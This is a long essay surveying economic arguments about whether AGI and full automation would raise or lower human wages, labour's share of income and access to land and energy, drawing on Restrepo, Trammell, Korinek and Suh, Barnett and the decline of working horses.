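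In one version of the model, Smith is right about the direction of wages. Restrepo lets AI do scientific research as well, so growing compute improves technology, which makes every unit of compute more productive. The value of compute then rises, and wages rise with it. How fast they rise depends on how quickly new ideas become harder to find, which he represents by a number β. Technology grows at the growth rate of compute divided by β, and output grows at the sum of the growth rates of compute and technology. If compute grows by 30% a year and β is 3, technology and wages grow by 10% a year and output by 40%. Workers would get richer quite fast, but their share of income would still shrink towards zero.

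Returns to compute could also diminish. Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025) note in *Discussion*, their published comment on the paper, that scarce materials such as rare earths could limit growth even with AGI. Each new unit of compute would then add less than the one before, so A and the ceiling on human pay would both keep falling.

Smith's account may fit the early years of AGI best, when compute is scarce. Restrepo suggests that demand from a few "killer apps" could keep AI out of the rest of the economy for a while. His main candidate is scientific research, since an economy behind the scientific frontier does best by prioritizing research.

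### Labour's share of income

The labour share can be no higher than human compute as a fraction of all compute:

labour share ≤ C / (Q + C).

Restrepo cites estimates that a human brain performs between 10¹⁶ and 10¹⁸ operations a second. At the low end, 8 billion people together perform 8 × 10²⁵ operations a second. If computers had the same capacity, labour's share of all income could be at most half. If computers could perform 10³⁰ operations a second, labour's share could be at most 0.008%.

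Epoch AI estimates in *Largest AI Data Center* that the world's AI computing capacity at the end of March 2026 equalled 20.2 million of Nvidia's H100 chips. An H100 can perform 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations a second, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation*. The total is therefore about 4 × 10²² operations a second, equivalent to four million brains at the low estimate.

| Total compute, operations per second | Highest possible labour share if a brain does 10¹⁶ | Highest possible labour share if a brain does 10¹⁸ |
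|---|---|---|
| 4 × 10²² (March 2026) | 99.95% | 99.9995% |
| 8 × 10²⁵ | 50% | 99% |
| 8 × 10²⁷ | 1% | 50% |
| 10³⁰ | 0.008% | 0.8% |

So far the bound has no practical effect, since the actual labour share is only about 60%. But Epoch AI estimates that the stock of AI compute tripled in 2025. If it kept tripling every year, it would match the low estimate of human compute in about seven years and reach 10³⁰ in less than sixteen.

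These numbers are very rough. The chip count is the least uncertain, though most of the underlying estimates in Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* could be off by a factor of about 1.5 either way. The brain estimates differ by a factor of a hundred, and a brain's operations may be a poor guide to what a computer would need. If AI could match a worker with 10¹⁴ operations a second, matching all of humanity would take only twenty times the compute that existed in March 2026. Many jobs would also require robots, which a count of chips doesn't include.

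Benzell is more than 90% confident that the labour share will fall a long way within a century of AGI, perhaps to between 5% and 20%. He puts the chance of it dropping below 1% in that time at less than 10%. Fradkin also thinks a share below 1% is unlikely, and doubts that we can learn much about the next hundred years from results about the infinite future.

### The no-AGI zone

Restrepo argues that workers as a group cannot end up earning less than they did before any automation by AI. Suppose a small but representative group of workers moves to a zone without AGI and produces everything in the old way. With constant returns, they can earn as much per head there as people did before. The rest of the economy loses the output those workers would have added, which equals what it was paying them. A competitive economy already produces as much as it can, so the move cannot increase total output.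 The workers' current pay must therefore be at least as high as the old pay.

In the dinner economy, two people in the zone could make one dinner a day together. If they left, the rest of the economy would lose 1.6 dinners, so they are better off staying.

The proof shows that average pay can't fall, but some people's pay still can. Suppose the ten people are five bakers who can only bake and five winemakers who can only make wine. Before the machines, they split the dinners equally and got half a dinner each. With AGI, each winemaker earns 0.8 of a dinner and each baker earns 0.2. The average is still half a dinner, but the bakers have lost 60% of their pay. They can't escape to the zone by themselves because they would have bread but no wine, and the winemakers have no reason to join them on the old terms.

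Restrepo also concedes that the argument no longer holds if the zone's inhabitants need land or energy, because they would have to bid against the AGI economy for them. He offers a weaker guarantee, that wages and the income from land and other scarce resources would still rise combined. He writes, "We own these other factors just as we own labor", but the guarantee is little help to someone who owns no land.

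Benzell adds tools to the list. He worries that investors would stop building equipment for people because equipment for AI was more profitable. People in the zone would then need to recreate an economy when nobody was making the machinery for it. Fradkin calls the argument "ridiculous", at least as a description of anything that might happen. Both still expect the conclusion to hold. Benzell put the chance that average real wages would be higher a century after AGI at 70%, and Fradkin put it at 80%. Reading the paper raised Benzell's figure by one percentage point.

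The comparison is also with an economy that has no compute at all, whereas people today already work with computers. Thompson and colleagues think it unclear whether workers would gain by going from today's partial automation to full automation. For example, suppose the dinner economy has 1,000 units of compute, but the machines can so far make only bread. All ten people make wine, bread is practically free, and each person earns a whole dinner a day. When someone discovers how to automate wine, the workers' pay drops to 0.8 of a dinner, which is still more than the half a dinner their ancestors had.

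### Gradual or sudden

How workers fare on the way to AGI depends, in Restrepo's model, on whether the world runs short of compute or of good algorithms.

A paralegal files documents, drafts contracts and interviews witnesses. Suppose AI could do all three but compute is scarce. Firms automate filing first, because it takes the least compute, and paralegals gradually move into the other two tasks. Their pay falls for a time, because those still filing compete with machines. Once they have all moved on, pay recovers, because more compute elsewhere makes their remaining work more valuable. Firms automate drafting next. They automate interviewing, which takes the most compute, only when paralegals' pay has risen to the cost of replacing them, so this doesn't change their pay suddenly either. Total wages rise throughout.

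If algorithms are the limit, some compute stays unused until someone discovers how to use it. Firms automate tasks in the order these discoveries come, each as soon as they can. Employment in that task drops at once, and pay can suddenly rise or fall. Pay always falls when the last task is automated. Until then, paralegals earned a premium because firms wanted to automate work that only paralegals could do. In the dinner economy, winemakers lost a fifth of their pay when the last task was automated. If that task had been baking, and the bakers could do nothing else, their pay would have fallen from a whole dinner to 0.2 of one.

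Restrepo expects inequality to rise sharply in this second case, as some people earn large temporary premiums while others lose their livelihoods. He sees helping workers share these risks as a central policy question.

The evidence is mixed on whether compute or algorithms limit automation more. Thompson and colleagues cite a 2024 analysis of tasks that computer vision could already do. It found that people would remain cheaper for decades even if the cost of automation halved every year, which suggests a gradual transition. But the cost of running language models has fallen much faster than that. If the other costs of automating a job fell as fast, firms would not wait decades to automate it. Restrepo and his commentators both expect compute to hold back the automation of some tasks and algorithms to hold back others.

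### Where the assumptions could fail

Restrepo's ceiling on pay depends on every task being replicable at a finite cost. If some human work couldn't be replicated, no machine's cost would limit what people earned from it. Thompson and colleagues give the example of athletes, whose work has value because humans are struggling and achieving. They also show that growth in the model requires AI to do only some set of tasks that lets output grow without bound. In their example, the value of the remaining human work also stays bounded, so pay for irreplaceable work would keep rising only if the work were also a bottleneck. Restrepo finds it hard to imagine work in sport or the arts that meets both conditions, and thinks such work could sustain rising pay for only a select few.

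If replacing a worker takes a very large but finite amount of compute, as is plausible for much physical work, pay still has a ceiling, but a higher one. If a bottle of wine took 98 units of compute instead of 8, winemakers would earn 0.98 dinners a day. Their pay would hardly rise, even though replacing them would take about twelve times as much compute, because each dinner would then take 100 units and each unit would be worth less.

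Unbounded compute is the more questionable assumption. One of today's largest data centres uses about 1.1 gigawatts to run the equivalent of 700,000 H100s. At that efficiency, matching the low estimate of human compute would take around three times as much energy as humanity now uses. Reaching 10³⁰ operations a second would take more than four times the energy of the sunlight that falls on the Earth. Growth on that scale requires far more efficient chips or a great deal of construction in space.

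Thompson and colleagues doubt that chips will improve fast enough. The performance of ordinary processors rose by 52% a year between 1994 and 2003 but by only 4% a year between 2015 and 2018. The parallel chips used for AI have kept improving for longer, but they face the same physical limits. Smith suggests that the rising cost of chip factories could also limit compute, and he cites Rock's law, a rule of thumb that this cost doubles every four years.

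Spending has made up for this so far. The capacity of record-setting data centres has doubled every seven months since August 2024, according to Epoch AI. But growth in the capacity the world adds each quarter has slowed, from about sixfold a year in 2023 to about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. Restrepo takes the growth of compute as given, but someone has to pay for it. Benzell argues that in an economy like Restrepo's, growth would depend on how much of its income society saved and reinvested in more machines.

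If compute stopped growing, the labour share would settle at some level above zero. Pay would still have a ceiling, because one exists whenever AI can do the work, regardless of how much AI there is. The ceiling would be higher, though, because a unit of compute is worth more when compute is scarcer.

The last assumption is that markets are competitive and everyone earns the value of what they add. By Epoch AI's count, five companies owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. They might limit the supply of compute to keep its price high. Higher compute prices would raise the ceiling on people's wages by making them more expensive to replace, but would also make what they buy more expensive. If the same companies became the main employers, they could also pay people less than the ceiling.

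Thompson and colleagues are more concerned about politics. If nearly all income goes to the owners of AI, the owners may gain enough power to change how society divides its income. Workers' pay would then no longer match what they add to output.

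## Whether human and machine work complement each other

In Restrepo's model, pay stops rising because a computer can replace a person in any task at a fixed rate. If human work instead complements machine work even slightly, every additional machine makes an hour of human work worth more, and pay could keep rising. Pay rose for two centuries even though machines took over nearly all the tasks that people did in 1800.

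### Why past automation raised wages

In *AGI will not make labor worthless*, Tabarrok explains this mainly by cheaper output, more capital per worker and new tasks.

When firms cut costs by replacing people with machines, prices fall, and customers spend what they save on other things. As machines made food cheap, households bought more clothes and cars, and the firms that made them hired people. Sometimes demand for the automated product itself grows enough to create jobs. The printing press automated the slowest part of producing a book, but people wanted so many more books that the number of working authors rose sharply.

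Automation also gives each worker more capital to work with. As computers improved, firms bought more of them, and a secretary or engineer with a computer got more done than one without. The supply of machines can grow much faster than the supply of workers, so workers stayed scarce and much of the gain went to them.

New technology also creates new tasks. Esposito and Zhang (2026), in *AI and the Two Margins of Work*, cite an estimate that about 60% of American workers in 2018 had job titles that did not exist in 1940. As computers spread between 1982 and 1998, new firms added 2.8 million jobs a year, while existing firms lost a net total of about a million a year. Estimates of how fast new work appears conflict. By one count, the share of American work done under job titles introduced in the previous decade rose from 3.8% in 1990 to 11.4% in 2000. By another, which uses a different list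 of titles, it fell from 8.2% to 4.4%.

Economists who point to this history often accuse people who fear automation of the *lump-of-labour fallacy*, the assumption that there is a fixed amount of work, so every job a machine takes is gone for good. The accusation is central to *The "AI Job Apocalypse" Is a Complete Fantasy*, an essay from the venture capital firm a16z. *Will Artificial Intelligence Turn Out to Be a Dream Killer?* (2026), from the technology-policy think tank ITIF, adds that most of the replacement jobs are in existing occupations, such as personal training. Even Ricardo came to fear that machines would leave workers unemployed. Alex Imas, an economist at Google DeepMind and the University of Chicago, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that Ricardo was right about which jobs would disappear. But the share of Americans of prime working age who have a job is now the highest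 it has ever been outside 2000.

The lump of labor fallacy is the mistake of assuming that the amount of work to be done is fixed. But even if there is no limit to the work that people want done, the extra demand may go to machines if they can do all of it.

If machines could also do the new tasks, output would still get cheaper, but people could spend the money they save entirely on things that machines make. New tasks would still appear but would no longer favour people. Trammell and Korinek (2023), in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, point out that people have a finite set of mental and physical abilities. Machines with all of those abilities could do any task a person can do, including tasks nobody has thought of yet. Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, give the example of prompt engineering. The job is new, but it consists of deciding what one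 wants, writing it down, reading the result and judging whether to try again, all of which people did long before AI.

The remaining factor, capital per worker, could keep raising pay after full automation, but only if machines still make people more productive when production no longer requires human labor.

### Trammell's table

In *The ambiguous effect of full automation on wages*, Philip Trammell, head of economics at Epoch AI, uses "full automation" to mean that AI and robots can produce everything people consume without human help, and for less than people now earn for their part of the work. In almost any economic model, output would then rise sharply and the labour share would fall sharply, so wages could rise or fall.

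He writes output as Y = F(AK, BL), where K is capital, such as computers and robots, L is labour, and A and B stand for technology. Doubling A has the same effect as doubling capital, and doubling B has the same effect as doubling the number of workers. He then lets capital grow very large, keeps B fixed, and asks what happens to wages.

| Returns to scale | People and machines are gross but not perfect substitutes | People and machines are perfect substitutes |
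|---|---|---|
| Decreasing | Unclear | Wages fall |
| Constant | Wages rise | Unclear |
| Increasing | Wages rise | Wages rise |

Three of his production functions show how much depends on these assumptions. In each, B and L are both 1, and AK grows from 100 to 10,000.

| Output | Wage at AK = 100 | Wage at AK = 10,000 | Labour share at AK = 100 | Labour share at AK = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
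| (√(AK) + √(BL))² | 11 | 101 | 9% | 1% |
| AK + BL | 1 | 1 | 1% | 0.01% |
| √(AK + BL) | 0.05 | 0.005 | 0.5% | 0.005% |

If output is (√(AK) + √(BL))², machines can produce without people. When AK is 100 and BL is 1, the machines alone would produce 100 and the person alone would produce 1, but together they produce 121. The extra 20 grows to 200 when AK reaches 10,000. The worker earns 1 plus half of this extra output, so the wage rises even as the labour share shrinks.

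With AK + BL, working together adds nothing. Another worker produces 1 more unit whether there are a hundred machines or ten thousand.

With √(AK + BL), people and machines are again perfect substitutes, but returns are decreasing. Each additional worker or robot adds less than the one before, perhaps because land is limited. If a bigger economy instead made everyone in it more productive, wages would rise. With (AK + BL)², for example, the value of an extra worker grows from 202 to 20,002.

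Trammell thinks a worker could still earn a decent wage even if a robot could do the same job for a kilowatt-hour of electricity. People who doubt this, in Trammell's view, are assuming decreasing returns. That assumption is reasonable within one occupation, since translators' pay will fall if many cheap robots start translating. But if the whole economy grows with constant returns, a kilowatt-hour becomes expensive because it can produce many valuable things. This enriches the power company without necessarily making the worker poorer.

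### The unclear cases

If people and machines are perfect substitutes and returns are constant, output is AK + BL, where K is capital, L is labour, and B is what each worker adds. The wage then equals B, which the theory allows to be more or less than people earn today. As capital grows, labour's share of income approaches zero, but a worker still adds B. Albrecht (2026), in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, therefore goes too far in writing that perfect substitution would make labour worthless however much capital there was.

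B can even be high. In one of Trammell's examples, robots need equipment just as people do, and output is √(equipment × workers), where workers can be people or robots. A person with 100 units of equipment earns 5. If it takes 100 units of capital to build a robot, nobody will build one until each person has 100 units of equipment, and from then on the wage stays at 5 no matter how many robots there are. If a robot takes only 1 unit, the wage settles at 0.5. Trammell and Korinek compare the robots to immigrants with the same skills as the existing population, who leave wages unchanged once there is enough equipment for everyone.

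When workers can't change occupation, some may fare better than others. Trammell gives an example in which machines complement some workers and perfectly replace others. As the number of machines grows, pay rises for the workers they complement and stays the same for the workers they replace.

The other unclear case combines decreasing returns with some complementarity, and the answer depends on how strong each is. Economists measure complementarity by the *elasticity of substitution*. If wages rise by 10% relative to the cost of machines and firms respond by using 20% more machines per worker, the elasticity is 2. It is below 1 for gross complements, above 1 for gross substitutes, and infinite for perfect substitutes.

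In Trammell and Korinek's version, wages rise if the elasticity is less than 1 divided by the share of income that goes to factors in fixed supply. If that share is 5%, wages rise at any elasticity below 20. *Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium* (2026) puts the limit lower, at about 3, when AI is added while the stock of ordinary capital stays the same. The labour share in that model starts falling once the elasticity passes 1, so between 1 and about 3, more AI raises workers' pay but reduces their share of income.

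### When capital leaves the workers

Trammell says that non-economists tend to forget about returns to scale, while economists tend to make a different mistake, assuming that wages must rise if returns are constant and people complement machines at least a little. That is true if there is only one kind of capital. Relatedly, Acemoglu (2024) says the standard result that more capital raises wages holds only if the additional capital doesn't change the techniques firms use.

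Suppose firms can produce things in two ways, with machines alone or with workers who use equipment:

Y = A(1 − z)K + (zK)^α × (BL)^(1 − α).

Here z is the fraction of capital that firms use as equipment for workers, and A is how much a unit of capital produces without workers. Owners move capital between the two uses until it earns the same return in both.

Suppose there is one worker and 100 units of capital, with B equal to 1 and α equal to one half. If A is below 0.05, every unit of capital produces more with the worker than alone. If A is above 0.05, the worker keeps 1/(4A²) units of capital and earns 1/(4A).

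| Output of a unit of capital working alone (A) | Equipment left with the worker | Wage | Total output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 100 | 5 | 10 |
| 0.1 | 25 | 2.5 | 12.5 |
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 100 |
| 10 | 0.0025 | 0.025 | 1,000 |

Output grows a hundredfold while the wage falls to 1/200 of its earlier level. As A keeps rising, the wage approaches zero, even though returns are constant and people and machines still complement each other wherever they work together. The worker is as skilled as before but has lost nearly all her tools, because the capital is worth more in machines that work alone. More saving would not help her. With 1,000 units of capital instead of 100, she would have the same equipment and pay, because all the additional capital would go into those machines. This is what worried Benzell about Restrepo's no-AGI zone.

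The example seems to contradict *Robot Arithmetic* (Caselli and Manning, 2017), which proves, much as Simon had, that better technology must raise the wages of at least some workers if returns to scale are constant, markets are competitive and the interest rate doesn't change. All income goes to workers or the owners of capital, so if each unit of capital earns no more than before, the extra output has to go to workers.

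But in Trammell's example the return on capital rises from 0.05 to 10, and Caselli and Manning list a rising interest rate as one way their result can fail. Normally a high return encourages people to save, and the new capital brings the return back down. Here the return can't fall below A, because one more machine can always produce A by itself.

Better technology for workers could make up for the loss of equipment, if it came fast enough. Trammell and Korinek calculate that wages rise only if

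growth of B > α / (1 − α) × growth of A.

For wages to rise, B must grow more than half as fast as A if α is a third, which is roughly capital's share of income today. If α is one half, as in the table, B must grow faster than A. In Trammell's post, wages rise whenever A and B grow at the same rate, which is slightly too optimistic.

### The race between automation and investment

All of these examples start with machines that can already do everything. Korinek and Suh study how the economy might reach that point. They divide all work into small tasks, which are gross complements, and rank them by complexity, meaning how much computing a machine needs to do them. Machines can do every task below a certain level of complexity, and that level rises over time. In any task that machines can do, one unit of capital does as much as one worker.

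In an economy with eleven equally important tasks, ten machines and one worker, the worker's pay depends on how many of the tasks machines can do. If they can do only five, each of those gets two machines, while the worker has to divide her time among the other six. Her time is the scarcest resource, so she earns much more than a machine. If machines can do ten tasks, each task gets one machine or one worker, and she earns the same as a machine. In general, with K machines and L workers, workers lose their premium once the fraction of tasks that machines can do reaches K / (K + L), which is ten elevenths here.

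With an elasticity of 0.5 between tasks, Korinek and Suh's formulas give these wages for the same economy:

| Tasks that machines can do | Wage |
|---|---|
| 0% | 1 |
| 50% | 3.3 |
| 70% | 4.7 |
| 80% | 3.7 |
| 90% | 1.2 |
| 91% or more | 1 |

The wage rises at first because people can leave the automated tasks to machines and concentrate on the rest. It falls when there are too many people for the tasks that remain. The fall is more sudden if the tasks are harder to substitute for one another. With an elasticity of substitution of 0.2, wages climb steeply until machines can do about 83% of tasks, and then drop by about 85%.

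Investment can postpone this. With a hundred machines per worker, people keep a premium until machines can do 99% of tasks. Wages therefore depend on whether automation reduces the number of tasks left for people faster than investment makes people scarcer relative to machines.

If there is no limit to how complex tasks can be, some will always remain for people. Whether there are enough depends on how thick this tail of complex tasks is, or in other words how slowly machines use it up. With the parameters Korinek and Suh chose for their simulations, capital can grow by 18% a year in the long run. There are three possible outcomes:

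- If the fraction of tasks left to people shrinks by up to 9% a year, wages grow twice as fast as it shrinks. At 1% a year, wages and output grow by about 2%, much as they have in rich countries over the past century.
- Between 9% and 18%, wages still grow, but faster automation now makes them grow more slowly, because investment cannot keep up.
- Above 18%, wages eventually fall to what a machine earns and stay there.

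A government that wanted wages to grow as fast as possible would therefore hold the rate of automation at 9% a year. Eventually, the economy would produce only a tiny fraction of what it could have produced with full automation.

It seems more likely that task complexity has a limit, since the human brain has finite computing power. If so, machines will eventually be able to do every task, and wages will collapse no matter how much people save. In a simulation where machines take 20 years to get there, wages grow slightly and then collapse before machines can do everything. In one where machines take five years, wages collapse after about three. The economy then grows by 18% a year while wages stay flat.

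Wages can recover from a collapse if there are still some tasks AI can't do. In another of the simulations, AI quickly automates a large fraction of tasks but leaves a long tail unautomated. Wages collapse, then start to grow again around the ninth year, once investment has caught up. Automating research could also restart wage growth, because better technology makes both people and machines more productive.

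Trammell disputes Korinek and Suh's prediction of how low wages would fall. They fit a formula to today's economy, then make people and machines perfect substitutes while keeping another of the formula's parameters fixed. Trammell sees no particular reason to keep that parameter fixed. Other versions of the formula fit today's data equally well but give very different answers. If the elasticity today is 0.5, for example, one such version predicts a wage after full automation a hundred times as high, and another predicts a wage a hundredth as high.

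Trammell says he confirmed this with Korinek, and their joint review contains the same criticism. In it, they still treat the initial rise in wages as robust. They also think it is important that simply speeding up the process that has raised wages for centuries could eventually lower them.

### The best labour share for workers

For now, more automation may still raise wages. Autor and Kausik (2026), in *Resolving the automation paradox*, start from the fact that the average wage is the labour share multiplied by output per worker. Automation lowers the labour share but raises output per worker, so wages can peak at some labour share. Autor and Kausik prove that with constant returns and competitive markets, this share depends only on capital per worker.

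They estimate that the labour share is above this level in the United States and eleven other rich countries. In the US, reducing the labour share by 1%, say from 60% to 59.4%, would raise wages by 2.4%. They also estimate that the falling labour share accounts for 16% of American real wage growth between 1954 and 2019.

These estimates describe small changes at today's level of capital per worker, when people and machines are still gross complements (with an estimated elasticity of 0.92 for the US and 0.72 for the other countries), and do not extend to full automation. If the amount of capital is fixed, wages fall to zero when the labour share does, so further automation must at some point start to reduce pay. Pay can keep rising as the labour share approaches zero, as in Trammell's production function (√(AK) + √(BL))², but only because capital keeps growing.

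Even the estimate for today depends on the units used to measure capital, a problem similar to the one Trammell found in Korinek and Suh's. In the simplest version of the model, where the elasticity is exactly 1, the wage-maximizing labour share is 1 divided by the natural logarithm of capital per hour of work. If workers have $200 of capital for each hour they work, that share is 19%. But if the same capital is measured in thousands of dollars, the logarithm of 0.2 is negative, and any fall in the labour share reduces wages. The choice of units determines what the model holds constant as automation proceeds, and no choice is obviously correct.

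### What the disagreement turns on

Returns to scale are the easiest of these quantities to measure, at least for today's economy. According to Trammell and Korinek, natural resources earn less than 5% of income, so Trammell considers constant returns a reasonable approximation for an economy not too different from ours.

Albrecht says that most estimates of the elasticity of substitution are well below 1, while Autor and Kausik cite a range from 0.5 to 1.5. But all these estimates come from an economy in which production still requires people. Trammell told Patel that in a sense nothing has yet been completely automated. Even for computers and electronics, about half of the value goes to labour somewhere along the supply chain. Economists therefore have no fully automated industry in which to measure how much a person would still add.

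The elasticity of substitution between tasks also affects wages, sometimes in an unexpected direction. In *Data-Driven Automation* (2026), data make machines steadily more productive. If tasks are complements, wages eventually stagnate because the gains from better machines exactly offset the losses from displacement. If tasks are good enough substitutes, people can keep some of them permanently, and wages continue to grow.

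The tail of complex tasks is even harder to measure, because nobody knows how much computing a task requires until a machine can do it. Imas complains that the main American database of what each job involves is rarely updated and of very low quality, and that economists don't know how people's spending would change as automated goods got cheaper.

A falling labour share would be weak evidence about whether wages will rise or fall, since the share falls in all of Trammell's examples. Forethought's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* argues that the share will probably approach zero, but takes no position on whether wages will rise.

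The return on capital is more informative. Caselli and Manning argue that, with constant returns to scale and competitive markets, average pay can fall only if the return on capital rises or machines become more expensive relative to consumer goods. Economists can track both. Machines have mostly been getting cheaper, which is good for workers. But Patel points out that an H100 chip costs more to rent now than it did three years ago, even though better chips have come out since. The rent on one chip is weak evidence about capital in general, but a broad and lasting rise in the return on capital would be a reason to worry about wages.

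## Competition for land and energy, and wages below subsistence

Even if an hour of work buys more and more machine-made goods, it may not buy enough food. People need land and energy to live, and machines can use both. Restrepo concedes that his guarantee for average wages fails if workers have to bid against the AGI economy for land and energy. Thompson and colleagues note that the guarantee would then hold only if AI replaced materials, space and energy as well as labour.

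### Barnett's argument

Matthew Barnett made the best-known case for pessimism in a January 2025 article for Epoch AI. He argues that because AGI is software, the number of AI workers can grow as fast as the hardware they run on. The world's computing capacity doubles every few years, whereas doubling the American railway network would be an enormous project. If AI workers multiply faster than factories and roads, each additional worker adds less output, and wages fall.

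He writes output as

Y = A × L^a × K^b × W^c.

L is labour from people or AIs, K is other capital such as factories, W is land, and A is technology. The exponents add up to 1, so doubling labour, capital and land together doubles output. In a competitive market, each exponent is that input's share of income, and the wage is a × Y / L.

Suppose labour receives 60% of income, capital 30% and land 10%. If AI multiplies the labour supply by a thousand and nothing else changes, the wage drops to about 6% of what it was. Barnett warns that this is misleading, because AGIs would also build factories. If capital grows a thousandfold too, output grows by a factor of 1,000^0.9, or about 501. That output is shared among a thousand times as many workers, so the wage roughly halves. If better technology also doubles output, the wage returns to about its old level.

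The worker can now rent much less land. Land still earns 10% of income, so rents rise 501-fold, while the wage halves. Someone whose pay used to cover the rent on 1,000 square metres can now afford about one. Doubling A doesn't change this, because it doubles rents as well as wages.

Food is in between, because producing it takes labour and machinery as well as land. The table shows how much of a good a worker can still buy, compared with before, if technology stays the same. That amount depends on land's share of the good's cost.

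| Land's share of the cost | Labour and capital grow 1,000-fold | 1 million-fold | 1 billion-fold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 71% | 50% | 35% |
| 10% | 50% | 25% | 13% |
| 33% | 10% | 1% | 0.1% |

If land is a third of the cost of food, a worker can buy only a tenth as much food after a thousandfold expansion. Farming would have to become ten times as productive to make up for that.

Barnett thinks innovation may well outpace scarcity for many years. For wages not to fall, technology's growth rate has to exceed the growth rate of labour and capital multiplied by land's share. If labour and capital both tripled every year, as the stock of AI compute did in 2025, and land's share was 10%, technology would have to improve by about 12% a year. He doubts any such pace can last forever. Even 1% a year for 30,000 years would multiply productivity by about 10^129, far more than the number of atoms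 in the observable universe.

Once innovation slows, the economy would resemble the one Thomas Malthus described, in which population grows until the land can barely support it. According to *The economics of transformative AI*, land was the most important input in that economy, and an additional worker produced just enough to live on. Wages couldn't stay below subsistence for long, because people starved and labour became scarcer.

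AGI removes the floor that subsistence puts under wages. If people starve while AIs continue to do the same work, labour doesn't become scarce, so wages can keep falling until they only just cover the upkeep of a machine, which is mostly energy. Barnett expects AGIs eventually to get more work out of each unit of energy than people do, since they don't get tired or lazy. It is unclear whether today's hardware already does. A human body runs on about 100 watts, while one of the largest data centres uses around 1,600 watts per H100 chip or equivalent, though one chip can serve many users at once.

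Korinek and Suh get a similar result even if there are always some tasks that machines can't do. In their scenario where wages would otherwise grow by about 2% a year, they add a resource in fixed supply that earns 10% of income. Wages then peak after about ten years, and after 25 years a worker earns no more than a machine. The shortage of the fixed resource lowers the return on new machines until people stop saving to build more of them, so machines never become plentiful enough to keep workers scarce relative to them. The wage settles at the amount needed to cover a machine's wear and the interest on its cost, which may or may not be enough to feed a person.

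Automating research pushes wages up in their model. They expect both effects in reality, but have no model that combines them.

### Barnett's estimates

Barnett guesses a one in three chance that wages will crash below subsistence by 2045, and a two in three chance by 2125. His guesses allow for laws that protect human workers, for customers who prefer people, and for reluctance to let AGIs govern and manage. He didn't calculate the numbers from his equation, but *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) reports them as what "economic models suggest". Benzell, on Empiricrafting, gives almost the opposite forecast, a 70% chance of higher average wages.

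Barnett returned to the subject in October 2025 in *Life after work*, written with Besiroglu and Erdil. They still expect full automation to make wages collapse, "potentially below subsistence level", but give no new probabilities. They mostly argue that people will be much richer anyway. They have a stake in this, because they want to automate all work as soon as possible and end the essay by advertising for engineers.

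### What happened to the horses

People who worry about wages falling below subsistence often point to horses. The economist Wassily Leontief made the comparison in 1983, as Brynjolfsson and McAfee recount in *Will Humans Go the Way of Horses?* Between 1840 and 1900, the number of horses and mules in the United States grew sixfold, even as railways replaced stagecoaches. The internal combustion engine followed, and by 1960 the number had fallen by nearly 88%. *Learning (more) from horse employment history* attributes the decline to engines eventually replacing horses in practically every kind of work, which canals and railways had not done.

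England had 3.25 million working horses in 1901 and fewer than two million by 1924. According to a passage quoted in *Horse-Drawn Carriage, Dublin c1900*, there was always some wage at which all of them could have kept their jobs, but it was too low to pay for their feed. Tabarrok notes in *What about the horses* that Barnett and the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz agree that human labour will still be worth something, but think it may likewise be worth less than it costs to stay alive.

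Olmstead and Rhode (2001), in *Reshaping the Landscape*, estimate that a grown farm horse ate the crops from about three acres a year. Feed for horses and mules took up 93 million acres of American cropland at the peak in 1915. That was probably more than a quarter of the harvested area, since the share was 27% in 1910 (Historical Statistics of the United States). By 1960, feed took up only 5 million acres. Horses also needed care, and by 1944 tractors were saving farmers about 760 million hours of that work a year.

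Smith, on Noahpinion, thinks feed mattered less to the decline of horses than the city land used for stables and the time people spent caring for the animals. Horses did disappear from cities first. The number kept outside farms fell from 3.45 million in 1910 to 380,000 in 1925, when the number of work animals on farms was still close to its peak.

Horses lost their jobs because their work had become worth so little, even as their feed got cheaper. Olmstead and Rhode think the land freed by tractors almost certainly pushed crop prices down. In Barnett's scenario, however, people would face falling pay and rising food prices at once.

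In other ways, people are much better placed than horses were. Horses belonged to farmers and cab companies, who could stop breeding them when they were no longer profitable. Horses also couldn't retrain, a point Annie Lowrey makes jokingly in an Atlantic article quoted by DeLong (2026) in *The Vibe-Horsing Coal-&-Steam Revolution of the 1700s*. People can, but retraining is useful only if there is better-paid work to move into, and AGI puts that in doubt.

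Brynjolfsson and McAfee put more weight on the fact that people, unlike the horses that tractors replaced, can own capital, vote and revolt. For example, a person can live off shares in a company whose machines replace workers.

Firms could still find customers if workers became too poor to buy their products. They could sell to landowners, shareholders and governments, or to other firms that are building power stations and chip factories. Brynjolfsson and McAfee point out that even if people wanted infinitely more transport, this would do little to raise the demand for horses.

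### Smith's condition

Smith concedes that comparative advantage protects people only if AI doesn't take the energy and land they need. People need energy, unlike compute. If more energy is all it takes to make more AI, he writes, "it could make economic sense to starve human beings". He sees two milder precedents. Agribusiness takes most of the Colorado River's water, and households sometimes run short. In India in the late nineteenth century, growing crops for export is thought to have worsened a famine that killed millions.

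In the original essay, Smith hoped that the cost of chip factories would limit AI before energy did, and expected most governments to step in if it didn't. In his 2026 preface, he calls for some legal limit on data centres, though perhaps not the hard cap that Senator Bernie Sanders wants. In August 2026, Noahpinion's *Banning data centers would blow up the U.S. economy* described two ways to protect people, either by sharing out the income from AI or by reserving enough natural resources for human use. New York and Texas had just paused data centre construction. Smith favours limits in the long run, but he warned that widespread bans now would cut off the main source of American growth.

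A limit on the land and energy that AI can use would help people in two ways. It would hold down the price of food and housing, because people would mostly be bidding against each other. It would also keep compute scarce, so employers would be willing to pay people more to do the work instead. However, the limit would have to cover robots and their factories as well as data centres. It would also be weaker if only some countries adopted it, since AI companies elsewhere could still bid for fuel and food on world markets. People with no income would still be unable to buy food, even if it were grown on land that machines couldn't use.

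### How soon could land and energy run short?

Land and other natural resources earn less than 5% of income today. Even if they earned 5% and technology stood still, labour and capital would have to grow a millionfold to halve the average wage. But Barnett's equation keeps land's share constant. If other inputs can't easily replace land, its share will rise as they grow, and wages will fall faster than in the table.

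Data centres themselves take up little land. Andy Masley, quoted by Willison (2026), says that American farmers sold an area the size of Colorado between 2000 and 2024 and still grew more food than ever. That area is 77 times the land he says data centres will occupy in 2028, which would be less than a million acres, about a hundredth of the cropland that fed horses in 1915.

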